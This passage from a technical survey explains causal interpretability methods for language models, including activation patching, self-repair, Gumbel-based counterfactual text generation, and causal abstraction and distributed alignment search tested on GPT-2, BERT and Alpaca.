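The tracing measurements remain valid. Restoring those states brings back the answer, and ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject, which tracing had identified. Tracing shows which states are enough to recover an answer that noise has destroyed, while editing shows which weights can be changed to produce a new answer. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact, which fits the later results better than the idea that each fact has its own layer.

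### Effects that do not add up

In the illustrative example, the direct effect of 1.8 and the indirect effect of 0.6 add up to 2.4, not to the total effect of 3. The neuron matters more when the prompt contains "man". Giving it the value for "man" in the nurse prompt raises y by 0.3, but taking that value away in the man prompt lowers y by 0.6. The difference is the interaction between the neuron and the rest of the network:

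2.0 − 1.4 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.3

Divided by the original y of 0.5, this is the missing 0.6.

Vig and colleagues found little interaction among attention heads. The heads' separate indirect effects added up to within about 11% of their joint effect. For neurons in GPT-2 small, however, the separate effects added up to 4 while the joint effect was 112, so changing neurons one at a time would have missed nearly all of the joint effect.

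Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the interaction is small when the two prompts have similar effects inside the network, and zero when the later layers respond linearly. They think this explains the result for heads, since those prompts differed only in using "she" or "he". But when they ranked GPT-2's heads on the gender-bias task by the effect of inserting a value and then by the effect of removing it, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.60. Vig and colleagues inserted values, whereas researchers now usually remove them, and both results are called the indirect effect.

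The disagreement is clearer in a task about names. After a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should predict "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier identified 26 heads that are mostly responsible for this prediction. The usual score is the model's logit (the number it converts into a probability) for the right name minus its logit for the wrong one. Inserting the output of one name-copying head into a run on a prompt with other names raised the score by 2.58, the largest increase for any head, but removing that output from an intact run lowered the score by just 0.29. Replacing the outputs of all 26 heads lowered the score by about 4.8, but replacing those of all 144 lowered it by only 3.7, because the other heads make the wrong name more likely once the 26 no longer work.

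### Parts that compensate

A component can look unimportant because others compensate when it is disrupted. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter language model with 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much every later layer added to the logit of the original answer. Often a later attention layer added more than before, and some late feed-forward networks that normally lower the leading answer's logit lowered it less. For the middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss. Wang and colleagues had suspected that such backups come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without dropout.

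Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models from several families compensate for the removal of a single attention head, even on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right word but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for 0.3. The amount varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Possibly 30% of the compensation came from a rescaling step before the output, rather than from other heads or layers. In this step, the model divides its final list of numbers by a measure of their overall magnitude. Removing a head tends to reduce that magnitude, so the division amplifies whatever remains.

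A small effect from removing one head is therefore weak evidence that the head does nothing in normal use. Removing heads in groups can reveal backups, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and far more groups of three or more.

Layers can also counteract one another without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined seven model families and found that in five of them, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer has just added. GPT-2 is one of the two exceptions, so it may be a poor guide to newer models in this respect.

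### Choosing the replacement

The results also depend on what replaces the original input. When Vig and colleagues replaced professions with "person" and measured the probability of "they", the total effect in GPT-2 small was 7.5, and in GPT-2 medium the indirect effects spread much more evenly over the layers. In the names task, one head that helps detect the repeated name ranked second of 144 when the replacement prompt contained three different names. When the replacement swapped the two names, so that one still appeared twice, the head was not in the top 26. Both rankings are valid, because a head that detects repetition should behave the same way when both prompts contain a repeated name. In causal tracing the replacement is random noise, which can push activations outside their normal range.

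Researchers still use these methods widely. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), for example, applies activation patching to language models that read code with conflicting clues about what it does. The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) sorts research on network internals by the kind of mediator it uses, and calls for new kinds that people can understand without too much computation. Joshi and colleagues accept that replacing the parts of a circuit shows what those replacements do on the tested prompts, but not that the circuit alone is responsible for the behaviour.

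Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested whether the measured effect of one head still holds after another head has changed. Patching one head at a time can't generally settle this, because it leaves out the runs in which both heads change. They added those runs for two connected heads in the names circuit. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the effect of the later, name-copying head by only 2.62% of that effect's typical size. But the experiment set the later head's output by hand, so it doesn't show what that head would have produced by itself after the change.

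## Finding what a language model would have written

The experiments on GPT-2 measured how the probability of the next word changes when someone alters part of the network. In ordinary use, a language model then picks a word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose a model has written a paragraph about tulips, and an engineer then edits the model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris. If she runs the edited model on the same prompt, it will probably write a different paragraph about tulips, but the unedited model probably would too, because the random draws are new. Running the model again therefore doesn't tell her whether the edit would have changed the original paragraph.

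In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2025) ask what a text would have been if an altered version of the model had written it with the same random draws. They follow Pearl's three steps, treating the random draws as the noise. For the restaurant reviews, an editor had to guess what a diner would have written, but here the altered model writes the counterfactual text.

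### One word, three candidates

To hold the draws fixed, one has to separate them from the model. The Gumbel-max trick does this. For each candidate token t, take the logarithm of its probability pₜ as its score, add a random number gₜ, and choose the token with the largest sum:

next token = the t with the largest log pₜ + gₜ

Each gₜ is a separate draw from the Gumbel distribution, which one can produce by drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log u). With this noise, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gave it. The texts are as varied as before, but all the randomness is now in the gₜ, which can stay the same while the model changes.

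Suppose a model has written "The waiter was slow", and an alteration makes it more likely to praise people. The table uses one possible set of noise values.

| | friendly | slow | rude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Original score | −0.69 | −1.20 | −1.61 |
| Noise | 0.40 | 1.30 | −0.20 |
| Original sum | −0.29 | **0.10** | −1.81 |
| Altered probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
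| Altered score | −0.36 | −1.61 | −2.30 |
| Altered sum, same noise | **0.04** | −0.31 | −2.50 |

With this noise, the altered model would have written "friendly". But from the observed word, we can infer only that "slow" had the largest sum, which requires its noise to exceed that of "friendly" by at least 0.51. After the alteration, the difference must be at least 1.25 for the word to remain "slow". The difference in the table is 0.90, so the word changes, but with a difference of 1.90 it would have stayed the same. Over all the noise that could have produced "slow", the word stays the same 65% of the time, becomes "friendly" 35% of the time, and never becomes "rude". Running the altered model again with new noise would produce "slow" only 20% of the time.

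The simplest way to sample suitable noise is to draw it repeatedly and keep only the draws that produce the observed word. This discards 70% of the draws here and would discard nearly all of them for a rare word. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) describes a faster way. The value of the largest sum doesn't depend on which token has it, so one can draw that value first and assign it to the observed token. One then draws the other tokens' sums from distributions cut off at that value, and subtracts each token's score from its sum to get the noise.

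To recover the noise for a whole text, one repeats this step at every position, using the original model and the preceding words. The altered model then generates a text from the start with the recovered noise, conditioning on its own earlier words at each step. If the new text is longer than the original, the extra positions get fresh noise, because the original text provides no evidence about the noise there.

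### Side effects of altering a model

This procedure can be checked, because the recovered noise reproduces the original text word for word if the alteration changes nothing. Any difference must therefore come from the alteration. The engineer couldn't draw that conclusion from her second paragraph about tulips.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied the method to GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, and Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They altered the models by editing stored facts, steering (shifting the representations in a chosen direction) and further training, then compared the original texts with their counterfactuals. They found that these common techniques had considerable unwanted side effects.

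This is a stricter test than the usual checks on edited facts. Meng and colleagues checked whether GPT-2 still preferred the right answer for subjects similar to the edited one. An edit can pass that check and still slightly shift many other probabilities, which adds up over a long text. If an edit changed the chosen word at 2% of positions, a 25-word text would remain identical about 60% of the time, but a 100-word text only 13% of the time.

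However, the amount of text that changes can exaggerate the damage. After the first different word, the model is continuing a different text, so later differences may result from that word alone. The length of the opening that the two texts share better indicates how strongly the alteration acts. Some changes also do no harm, since a paragraph about tulips may be just as good with a different adjective.

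### Other noise, other counterfactuals

The 65% for "slow" depends on the choice of Gumbel noise. Another way to pick a word is to divide a line from 0 to 1 into segments as long as the words' probabilities, draw one number evenly between 0 and 1, and choose the word whose segment contains it. This also gives every word the right probability, whatever the order of the segments. Yet the order affects the counterfactual. The table shows what the altered model would have written instead of "slow" under four noise models:

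| How the sampler picks a word | friendly | slow | rude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise | 35% | 65% | 0% |
| Line in the order friendly, slow, rude | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Line in the order friendly, rude, slow | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| Separate noise for each model | 70% | 20% | 10% |

All four give probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for the original model and 70%, 20% and 10% for the altered one, so no number of texts sampled from the two models could show which of the four is right. This is the distinction between interventions and counterfactuals in Pearl's hierarchy. Even when the interventional probabilities are the same, the counterfactual answers can differ completely. In Oberst and Sontag's example with four outcomes, one order of the segments makes the third outcome certain in the counterfactual, while another makes the fourth certain.

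They defend Gumbel noise with a condition that they call counterfactual stability. Let i be the outcome that occurred and j any other, with probabilities p before the change and p′ after it. The counterfactual outcome cannot be j if

p′ᵢ / pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ / pⱼ

In other words, the outcome should switch to j only if the change raised j's probability relative to that of the actual outcome. In the waiter example, the change multiplied the probability of "slow" by 0.67 and that of "rude" by 0.5. It would be odd for this change to switch the outcome from "slow" to "rude", since it made "rude" less likely, both absolutely and relative to "slow". The third row of the table permits this switch.

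Oberst and Sontag prove that Gumbel noise always meets the condition, and the example shows why. The alteration lowers the score of "slow" by 0.41 and that of "rude" by more, 0.69. Since "slow" had the larger sum of score and noise before, it still does with the same noise, whatever that noise was.

But Gumbel noise isn't the only way to satisfy stability. In the waiter example, stability rules out "rude" but allows "slow" to have any probability from one third to two thirds, because it doesn't determine how often an original "rude" would have become "slow" rather than "friendly". The second row of the table is also stable in this case, and it almost reverses the Gumbel answer. In 2019, Oberst and Sontag knew of no other stable mechanism that could represent every set of probabilities, and they left open whether one exists. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi,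 Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) cites later work on alternatives, as well as an objection by Haugh and Singal that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application, and that it sometimes permits counterfactuals it was designed to exclude.

The objection is most serious in medicine, for which Oberst and Sontag developed the method, because nobody can inspect the noise that determines how a patient responds to treatment. A language model's sampler, by contrast, is a program that can be inspected. Whether it uses Gumbel noise or a line with a known order, a counterfactual computed the same way is correct by construction. Someone who analyses a text without knowing how its sampler worked has to assume one of these methods.

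Researchers can also read a language model's probabilities directly from the network, whereas in medicine they have to estimate them from data. Oberst and Sontag simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and fitted a model to their records with glucose and diabetes left out. About 10% of the patients died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under a new treatment policy. In fact the policy was worse than the old one, and in one case they examined, it would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The error came from the fitted probabilities, not the noise model.

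### Keeping the noise instead of recovering it

Chatzi and colleagues independently developed a similar method, but they change words in the text rather than the model. They also keep the noise from the original run, so each counterfactual question has one answer instead of a range. Storing the noise for every token in the vocabulary at every position would take a lot of memory, so they store the state of the random number generator at each position and regenerate the noise from it. Restarting the generator from the original seed wouldn't be enough, because the second run begins partway through the text and would use the noise for the wrong positions.

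In the researchers' main example, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and loses everything when she touches its gold. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With new sampling noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the original noise, the next sentence matched the original, but the captain then wished for her lost love to return, and the story ended happily. When they renamed the ship instead, a rival captain appeared and defeated Lyra. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words of the story.

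The result for Maeve comes from a single set of random draws, and showing that her name tends to produce happy endings would require many stories. But the result shows how easily a small change can redirect a long text, which is a reason to be cautious about treating every later difference as a direct effect of the change.

Chatzi and colleagues also tested similarity on a larger scale. They took answers to 2,000 questions from Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B, replaced one random token at a time, and regenerated the text that followed. Reusing the noise kept the new text closer to the original, measured by the number of token edits needed to turn one into the other. This remained true when they sampled only from the most probable tokens, as many applications do, although stability is then no longer guaranteed. They also tested the line method on Llama, and its counterfactuals were closer to the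 original than fresh samples were, but less close than those made with Gumbel noise. If the same holds when one alters the model instead of a token, the choice of Gumbel noise probably didn't inflate the side effects that Ravfogel and colleagues found.

Chatzi and colleagues also tested for bias by asking the models to invent census records, with sex near the start of each record and occupation, income and education at the end. They then switched a person's sex and regenerated the later fields with the same noise. They also measured the direct effect on income by holding the fields in between fixed. In Llama's records, most men's incomes would have stayed the same or fallen had they been women, and most women's would have stayed the same or risen had they been men. A comparison of medians would not have shown this, because the men and women in the original records had equal median incomes.

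In the records Ministral wrote, Native American and Native Hawaiian people would have had more education if they had been of any other race, and Asian Americans would have had less. If the Asian Americans had been Black, their occupations would have shifted from science and engineering towards the humanities.

The noise model affects only some of these findings. The average change in income or education after a switch is the same for any noise model that reproduces the language model's probabilities, and one could estimate it with fresh samples. But the share of people whose income would have stayed the same depends on the noise, and Gumbel noise tends to keep income unchanged.

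### Uses beyond a single text

Shared noise can also reduce the number of samples needed to compare models. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) has several models answer with the same random draws, so that less of the difference between their scores is due to chance. On benchmark datasets, comparisons of models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions as with separate draws. When a strong language model judged pairs of answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, the share of wins differed between shared and separate draws. The paper suggests that one model's apparent advantage over another may therefore not be genuine. But people who use two chatbots get separate draws from each, so the share of wins under separate draws still describes what they will see.

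For longer texts, the main drawback is that the noise is tied to positions rather than meanings. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the recovered noise always raises the counterfactual probability of the observed token, as it raised "slow" from 20% to 65%. This makes sense while the two texts agree. After they diverge, the tenth word of the original still gets an advantage at the tenth position of the new text, where it may belong to a different sentence. If the altered model inserts one extra word early on, all the later noise is off by one position.

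*Gumbel Machine* (2026) infers noise that could have led a language model to produce a student's text, then adjusts how strongly that noise influences a new version. A stronger influence keeps the new version closer to the student's text. Since no sampler produced the student's text, there is no original noise to recover, and the new version is an approximate counterfactual, like an edited restaurant review.

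## Testing whether BERT follows a logical algorithm

Activation patching can measure how strongly a part of GPT-2 affects its output, but this alone does not show what that part computes. Two networks can also give identical answers by different methods. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses patching to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm specified in advance. The test uses BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

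### Adding three numbers

Their introductory example is a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. A person might add the first two and then the third:

S = x + y

answer = S + z

These equations form a high-level model, a small causal model of the algorithm the network may be following. If the network follows this algorithm, some location L inside the network should hold the sum S. Correct answers alone don't show that it does, because a network that added y and z first would be just as accurate.

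We can test the hypothesis with an interchange intervention. We run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the numbers at L. Then we run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the numbers at L with the recorded ones. If L holds x + y, it now holds 9 instead of 3, so the network must output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

One swap is weak evidence. If L held y + z, the network would compute 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. Recording from (4, 5, 9) would separate the two hypotheses, since the answer would be 12 if L holds x + y and 15 if it holds y + z. The prediction therefore has to be right for every pair of inputs a and a′:

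C(a, with S taken from a′) = N(a, with L taken from a′)

C is the output of the high-level model and N is the output of the network. The 1,000 possible inputs form 1,000,000 ordered pairs. If the equation holds for all of them, and a similar one holds for the location that stores z, then the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that interventions on the model and matching interventions on the network have matching effects.

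The method has three stages:

1. State an algorithm as a causal model.
2. Search for an alignment, which assigns the algorithm's variables to places in the network.
3. Use interchange interventions to test whether those places behave like the variables.

Like the probe for dessert, a probe for x + y could succeed at a location the network never uses. Geiger and colleagues point out a different limitation of attribution scores. If a network adds 3, 4, 5 and 2 by computing 3 + 4 and 5 + 2, Integrated Gradients gives each sum a score of 7, so the scores don't show which inputs went into which sum.

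### From words to sentences

The real test used a dataset of sentence pairs. In each pair, the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A program built the sentences from a template with four quantifiers (every, not every, some and no) and optional adjectives, adverbs and negation.

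The experiment used the hardest version of the dataset, whose training examples give a simple symbolic program just enough information to solve the rest. BERT labelled 88.5% of the test examples correctly, compared with 46.3% for an LSTM with no earlier language training. Both had scored above 99% on the training examples, so the LSTM had learned those without learning the general rule.

The algorithm that generated the correct labels has the shape of a tree. It starts by comparing the words in matching positions, then uses the results to compare phrases, and continues until it has compared the whole sentences. Consider this illustrative pair:

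- Some baker eats some fresh bread.
- Some baker eats some bread.

The algorithm finds that "fresh bread" is narrower than "bread". With "some" in front of both phrases, the narrower phrase implies the broader one, so the second sentence follows from the first. "No" reverses the direction, because someone who sells no chairs sells no old chairs.

This reversal allows a demanding test. In a second example, "every professor sells no chair" and "every professor sells no old chair", the second sentence again follows from the first, but the object phrase gets narrower instead of broader. The test copies only the relation between the object phrases into the example about bread. The algorithm then proceeds as if the first sentence said "some bread" and the second "some fresh bread", and outputs "neutral". A network that follows the algorithm must also output "neutral", although neither example is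 neutral by itself.

Geiger and colleagues tested 14 such relations, one at a time. For each, they used a simplified algorithm that computes that relation and works out everything else directly from the words. Testing every location in BERT would have taken too long, so they tested only the representations of the relevant words and two special tokens in 11 layers.

### A million swaps

For each relation and location, they took 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly and tried the swap on all 1,000,000 ordered pairs. They then looked for the largest subset of examples on which every swap succeeded, since even BERT made mistakes on the task and they didn't expect all the swaps to succeed.

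This is a graph problem in which each example is a point, and two points are joined if swaps between them succeed in both directions. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to one another, and the abstraction holds without exception on the examples in a clique. The researchers also required at least one swap within the clique to change the algorithm's output. Otherwise, a location with no influence on the network could pass, because swaps there succeed whenever the output should stay the same.

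For almost all the relations, they found that the abstraction held on a substantial subset of examples in BERT. The subsets were much smaller in the LSTM. The largest subset for the object phrases came from BERT's layer 4 representation at the position of the object's adjective in the first sentence ("fresh" in the example above). On those examples, this representation combines information from the adjectives and nouns of both sentences, and the later layers use the result to determine the label.

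Probes could predict the relation between the object phrases from nearly every location tested, whereas swaps worked at only a few. Subtracting the accuracy that the same kind of probe achieved on random labels made no real difference. However, a failed swap doesn't prove that the network ignores a location, because other locations may hold the same information and outweigh the change.

The results only partly support the claim that BERT follows the tree. Each of the 14 relations has its own subset, and an example in one subset may be missing from another. The experiment swapped only one relation at a time, so it didn't test whether BERT combines them in the way the algorithm does. Requiring at least one swap to change the output is also lenient, since most swaps in a large clique could be ones that should change nothing.

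Besides whole sentences, BERT's training data included pairs of matching phrases labelled with the relation between them. Without these pairs, its accuracy fell to 54.5%, so the experiment doesn't show that BERT would learn the relations from sentence labels alone. But the phrase labels did not specify where to store a relation, or that BERT should use it when classifying whole sentences. The LSTM was trained on the same labels but showed little of the structure.

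### Where an algorithm works and where it fails

Researchers now usually summarise such tests by interchange accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Abstraction* that this equals ordinary accuracy if each input is swapped only with itself. An intermediate score is hard to interpret. A score of 78%, for example, could mean that the algorithm describes the network roughly on all inputs, or exactly on some and wrongly on others.

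Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, return to the graph to distinguish these cases. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate a formula about six symbols:

((t₂ ≠ t₄) and (t₀ ≠ t₅)) or (t₁ = t₃)

The formula is "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are the three comparisons. The researchers found a location that seemed to hold the final answer, with an interchange accuracy of about 78%. They then searched for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs could be swapped successfully in both directions. "A and B" was false for nearly all the inputs in this group. The answer for such inputs is the same as C, which suggests that the location holds C rather than the final answer.

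The 78% interchange accuracy fits this explanation. Each comparison is true half the time, so "A and B" is true a quarter of the time. If the location held C exactly, a swap would contradict the original hypothesis only when C is false in the input we copy from and "A and B" is true in exactly one of the two inputs. This would happen in ½ × 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 3/16 of swaps, so the accuracy would be 81%.

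Swaps also worked well among the remaining inputs, for which "A and B" is true. This result is less informative because the answer is always true for these inputs, so a swap has nothing to change.

Li and colleagues added "A and B" to the high-level model as a separate variable and found a location in the network where it fitted almost perfectly. They then repeated the procedure at an earlier location and separated A from B. They concluded that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than the logically equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)".

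They also applied the method to Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Each prompt listed ten events, such as John filling a cup with beer, and asked about one of them ("Who filled a cup?"). They hypothesized that the model finds the event's position in the list and then looks up the name at that position. Gemma answered over 98% of the questions correctly, but only 24% of pairs of prompts could be swapped in both directions. Using the method, they found that the hypothesis worked mainly for the first three events and the last one.

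A high score within such a group is expected because the procedure selects the group for its successful swaps. Accuracy on new prompts is better evidence. When the researchers assigned new prompts to groups using only the position of the event, interchange accuracy in the well-explained group was 90%. When they instead used a classifier trained on features from a sparse autoencoder, it was 98%. The model's activations thus contain information beyond the event's position about where the hypothesis works.

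In the third experiment, the researchers looked for a part of Llama 3.1 8B's representation of a city that carries the city's language but not its country, continent or time zone. The part they found had an interchange accuracy of only 14.3%. Bucketing produced one group made up mostly of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking ones, each with an accuracy of about 98%. These high scores are misleading because replacing the language of one Spanish-speaking city with that of another should not change the output, so a location with no influence on the output would also score well. Li and colleagues therefore treat the result as a failure to represent language in general. The 2021 rule that at least one swap must change the output would exclude a group with only one language.

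The method still depends on people to propose the first algorithm and to recognise what the inputs in a group have in common. In the logic task, the researchers already knew which comparisons to look for. Li and colleagues expect large, well-explained groups to be harder to find when an algorithm has several interacting variables.

### How far to trust a score

Interchange accuracy is usually an estimate from a sample of swaps, but papers often report it without a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats it as an average over two things that the researcher must declare: which inputs to use and which interventions to perform on them. If n independent swaps each score 0 or 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the sample average is within

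√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true one. For 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, that is 4.3 percentage points. The million swaps in the BERT study are not independent in this sense, because they reuse the same 1,000 examples. They say less about new examples than a million fresh draws would.

The formula also assumes that the researcher fixes n in advance. In practice, people check results as they come in and may stop when the score looks good. Asiaee therefore uses intervals that stay valid however often they check. The simplest kind is wider, at 9.5 points after 1,000 swaps. A more elaborate kind narrows quickly when the scores vary little, and in his experiments it typically needed 10 to 30 times fewer samples to show that a score exceeded a given threshold.

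Researchers may also want to concentrate on swaps they suspect will fail. This would bias the average, but they can correct for it by weighting the results. If they test one kind of swap twice as often as planned, they give each result of that kind half the weight.

The choice of interventions can matter far more than the margin of error. Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then compared it with the original under matching swaps. The best simplified network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but agreement fell to 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know the swap probability to interpret either one.

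An algorithm can have a high score with a narrow interval and still be the wrong description of the network. Asiaee calls this a problem of identification, which more sampling cannot solve. Some untrained networks can pass interchange tests if the alignment is flexible enough.

### What the general theory adds

The adder and the BERT study used a relatively simple kind of causal abstraction, in which each variable of the algorithm has its own separate set of neurons. *Causal Abstraction*, which appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, gives a more general definition. Let i be an intervention on the network, ω(i) the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ a function that translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an exact abstraction if, for every intervention that has a match,

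τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same result as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm.

The theory breaks any alignment into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. The paper illustrates them with a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

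y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y₃ = x₁ + x₂

output = (y₁ + y₂ + y₃) / 2

Dropping y₃ makes the output depend directly on x₁ and x₂. Merging y₁ and y₂ then gives a single variable, which can be reduced to two values according to which input is larger. This leaves a simple algorithm that finds which number is larger and returns it.

The paper presents this as an exact abstraction, but it fails an interchange test. When the input is (3, 5) and y₁ and y₂ are copied from (9, 1), the algorithm predicts 3, because the copied variable marks the first number as the larger one. The network outputs (8 + 0 + 8) / 2 = 8, because it uses the size of the difference, which the last operation discarded. Stopping after the second operation would give an exact abstraction, though a less simple one.

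Another example in the paper swaps several variables at once, which the BERT study did not do. The task is to decide whether two pairs of shapes both match or both differ. The algorithm has one variable for each pair, which records whether its shapes are the same. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs. Each test takes a base input and replaces both variables, each with its value from a separate source input, so there are 81³ = 531,441 tests. The network passes all of them because its designers chose the weights by hand to follow the algorithm.

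For networks that only approximately follow an algorithm, the theory doesn't specify how to compare the two outcomes, how often to include each intervention, or how to summarise the results. Interchange accuracy checks whether the outputs are equal and takes the average. Someone who can't tolerate rare failures might use the worst case instead.

Many of the methods in earlier sections test very small algorithms. Mediation analysis uses a chain of three variables, from the input through a component to the output. Removing a concept from a representation corresponds to an algorithm with a switch that disables whatever ability depends on the concept. This algorithm has no variable for the concept's value, so Elazar and colleagues could find out that BERT needs part-of-speech information to predict words, but not how BERT uses it.

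The theory also covers variables that share the same neurons. In the BERT study, each variable had to occupy the whole representation at one position. But suppose a network rotates two variables by 20 degrees and stores the result in two numbers, so that each number mixes both variables. Swapping one number would then change both variables. If we rotate the pair back, swap one coordinate and reapply the rotation, we change only one variable. Researchers don't know the right rotation for a trained network beforehand, so they have to learn it from the results of interventions.

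## Finding an algorithm's variables in Alpaca

A network trained to produce correct outputs doesn't have to store each variable in its own neurons. The next layer can read a variable from a weighted sum of a thousand neurons as easily as from one, and those neurons can also carry other variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search to find variables stored this way.

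Their example is a network with two neurons that computes "p and q", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

The answer is "true" if the output is positive, which happens only when p and q are both 1. Suppose the high-level model has one variable for p and another for q. We run the network on p = 0, q = 1 and copy in the p variable from a run on p = 1, q = 1. Both variables are now 1, so the answer should change to "true".

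The neurons (h₁, h₂) are (−0.34, 0.94) in the first run and (0.60, 1.28) in the second. Copying h₁ from the second run into the first gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still "false". Copying h₂ instead gives −0.86, also "false". But the two neurons are p and q rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating both pairs back gives (0, 1) and (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), which rotates forward to (0.60, 1.28) and produces an output of 0.08, or "true".

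### Learning the rotation

For a representation of any size, the procedure is

h′ = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ∘ R h_base + m ∘ R h_source]

R is the rotation, and m is a list of ones and zeros that marks the coordinates to copy from the source input. The symbol ∘ means multiplying two lists number by number. The marked coordinates span a linear subspace (a set of directions in the representation). Everything outside that subspace keeps its value from the base input.

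The method learns R from many pairs of inputs. For each pair, the high-level model gives the answer the network should output after the swap. The method performs the swap in the network, measures how far the network's output is from that answer, and adjusts R, but not the network's weights, to reduce the error.

Geiger and colleagues first trained a small network on the equality task from *Causal Abstraction*, which compares two pairs of objects. The search found subspaces for the two "same or different" variables with an interchange accuracy of up to 100%, while the best alignment with whole neurons reached only 73%. They then used a BERT model that judged pairs of sentences differing in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", some containing "not". The search again reached 100%, using one variable for the negation and one for whether the first word implies the second. These scores are somewhat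 inflated because they come from the same data that trained the rotation.

The two perfect scores had different explanations. Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the subspace for the relation between the words, and could then swap the first word alone with up to 98% accuracy. The subspace evidently held the two words rather than the relation between them. The original test couldn't distinguish these cases because swapping both words has the same effect on the answer as swapping the relation. In the equality network, the same attempt to extract one object from the "same or different" subspace was 51% accurate, about chance.

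### Is the price between the bounds?

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model that Stanford researchers made by training Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. Each prompt tells the model to say yes only if an item's price is between two bounds, such as $2.50 and $7.50, and then gives the price. Alpaca answered 85% of these prompts correctly. Wu and colleagues had trouble finding any task with an intermediate step that the open models of the time could do. Even for this task, they limited the gap between the two bounds to between $2.50 and $7.50 because Alpaca made too many errors otherwise.

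They compared four algorithms:

- **One boundary.** A variable records whether the price is above the lower bound.
- **Both boundaries.** A second variable records whether the price is below the upper bound.
- **Midpoint.** A variable holds the point halfway between the bounds, and the answer is yes if the price is within half the bracket's width of that point.
- **Bracket.** A single variable holds both bounds.

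All four give the right answer to every prompt, but they make different predictions about swaps. For example, suppose one prompt has a price of $1.50 and bounds of $2.50 and $7.50, and a second has a price of $9.50 and bounds of $3.50 and $8.50. The correct answer to both is no. If we copy "above the lower bound", which is true in the second prompt, into the first, the answer becomes yes, because $1.50 is below $7.50. If we copy the midpoint instead, it moves from $5 to $6, but the price is still too far away, so the answer stays no. The answer also stays no if we copy the bracket.

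The original search required the researcher to decide how many coordinates to swap. Alpaca's representation of each token has 4,096 numbers, so trying every size would take thousands of runs. Wu and colleagues' version, Boundless distributed alignment search, learns the size along with the rotation. It replaces the ones and zeros in m with a smooth function of the coordinate's position k:

mₖ = σ((k − start) / β) × σ((end − k) / β)

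Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises from 0 to 1 as z increases. The temperature β falls from 50 to 0.1 during training. For a block running from 0 to 300, coordinate 250 at first gets a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 350 gets 0.27. Moving the boundary slightly therefore changes the weights gradually, which lets training adjust it. By the end of training, the two weights are nearly 1 and 0. A single block is enough because the rotation can place the relevant directions next to one another.

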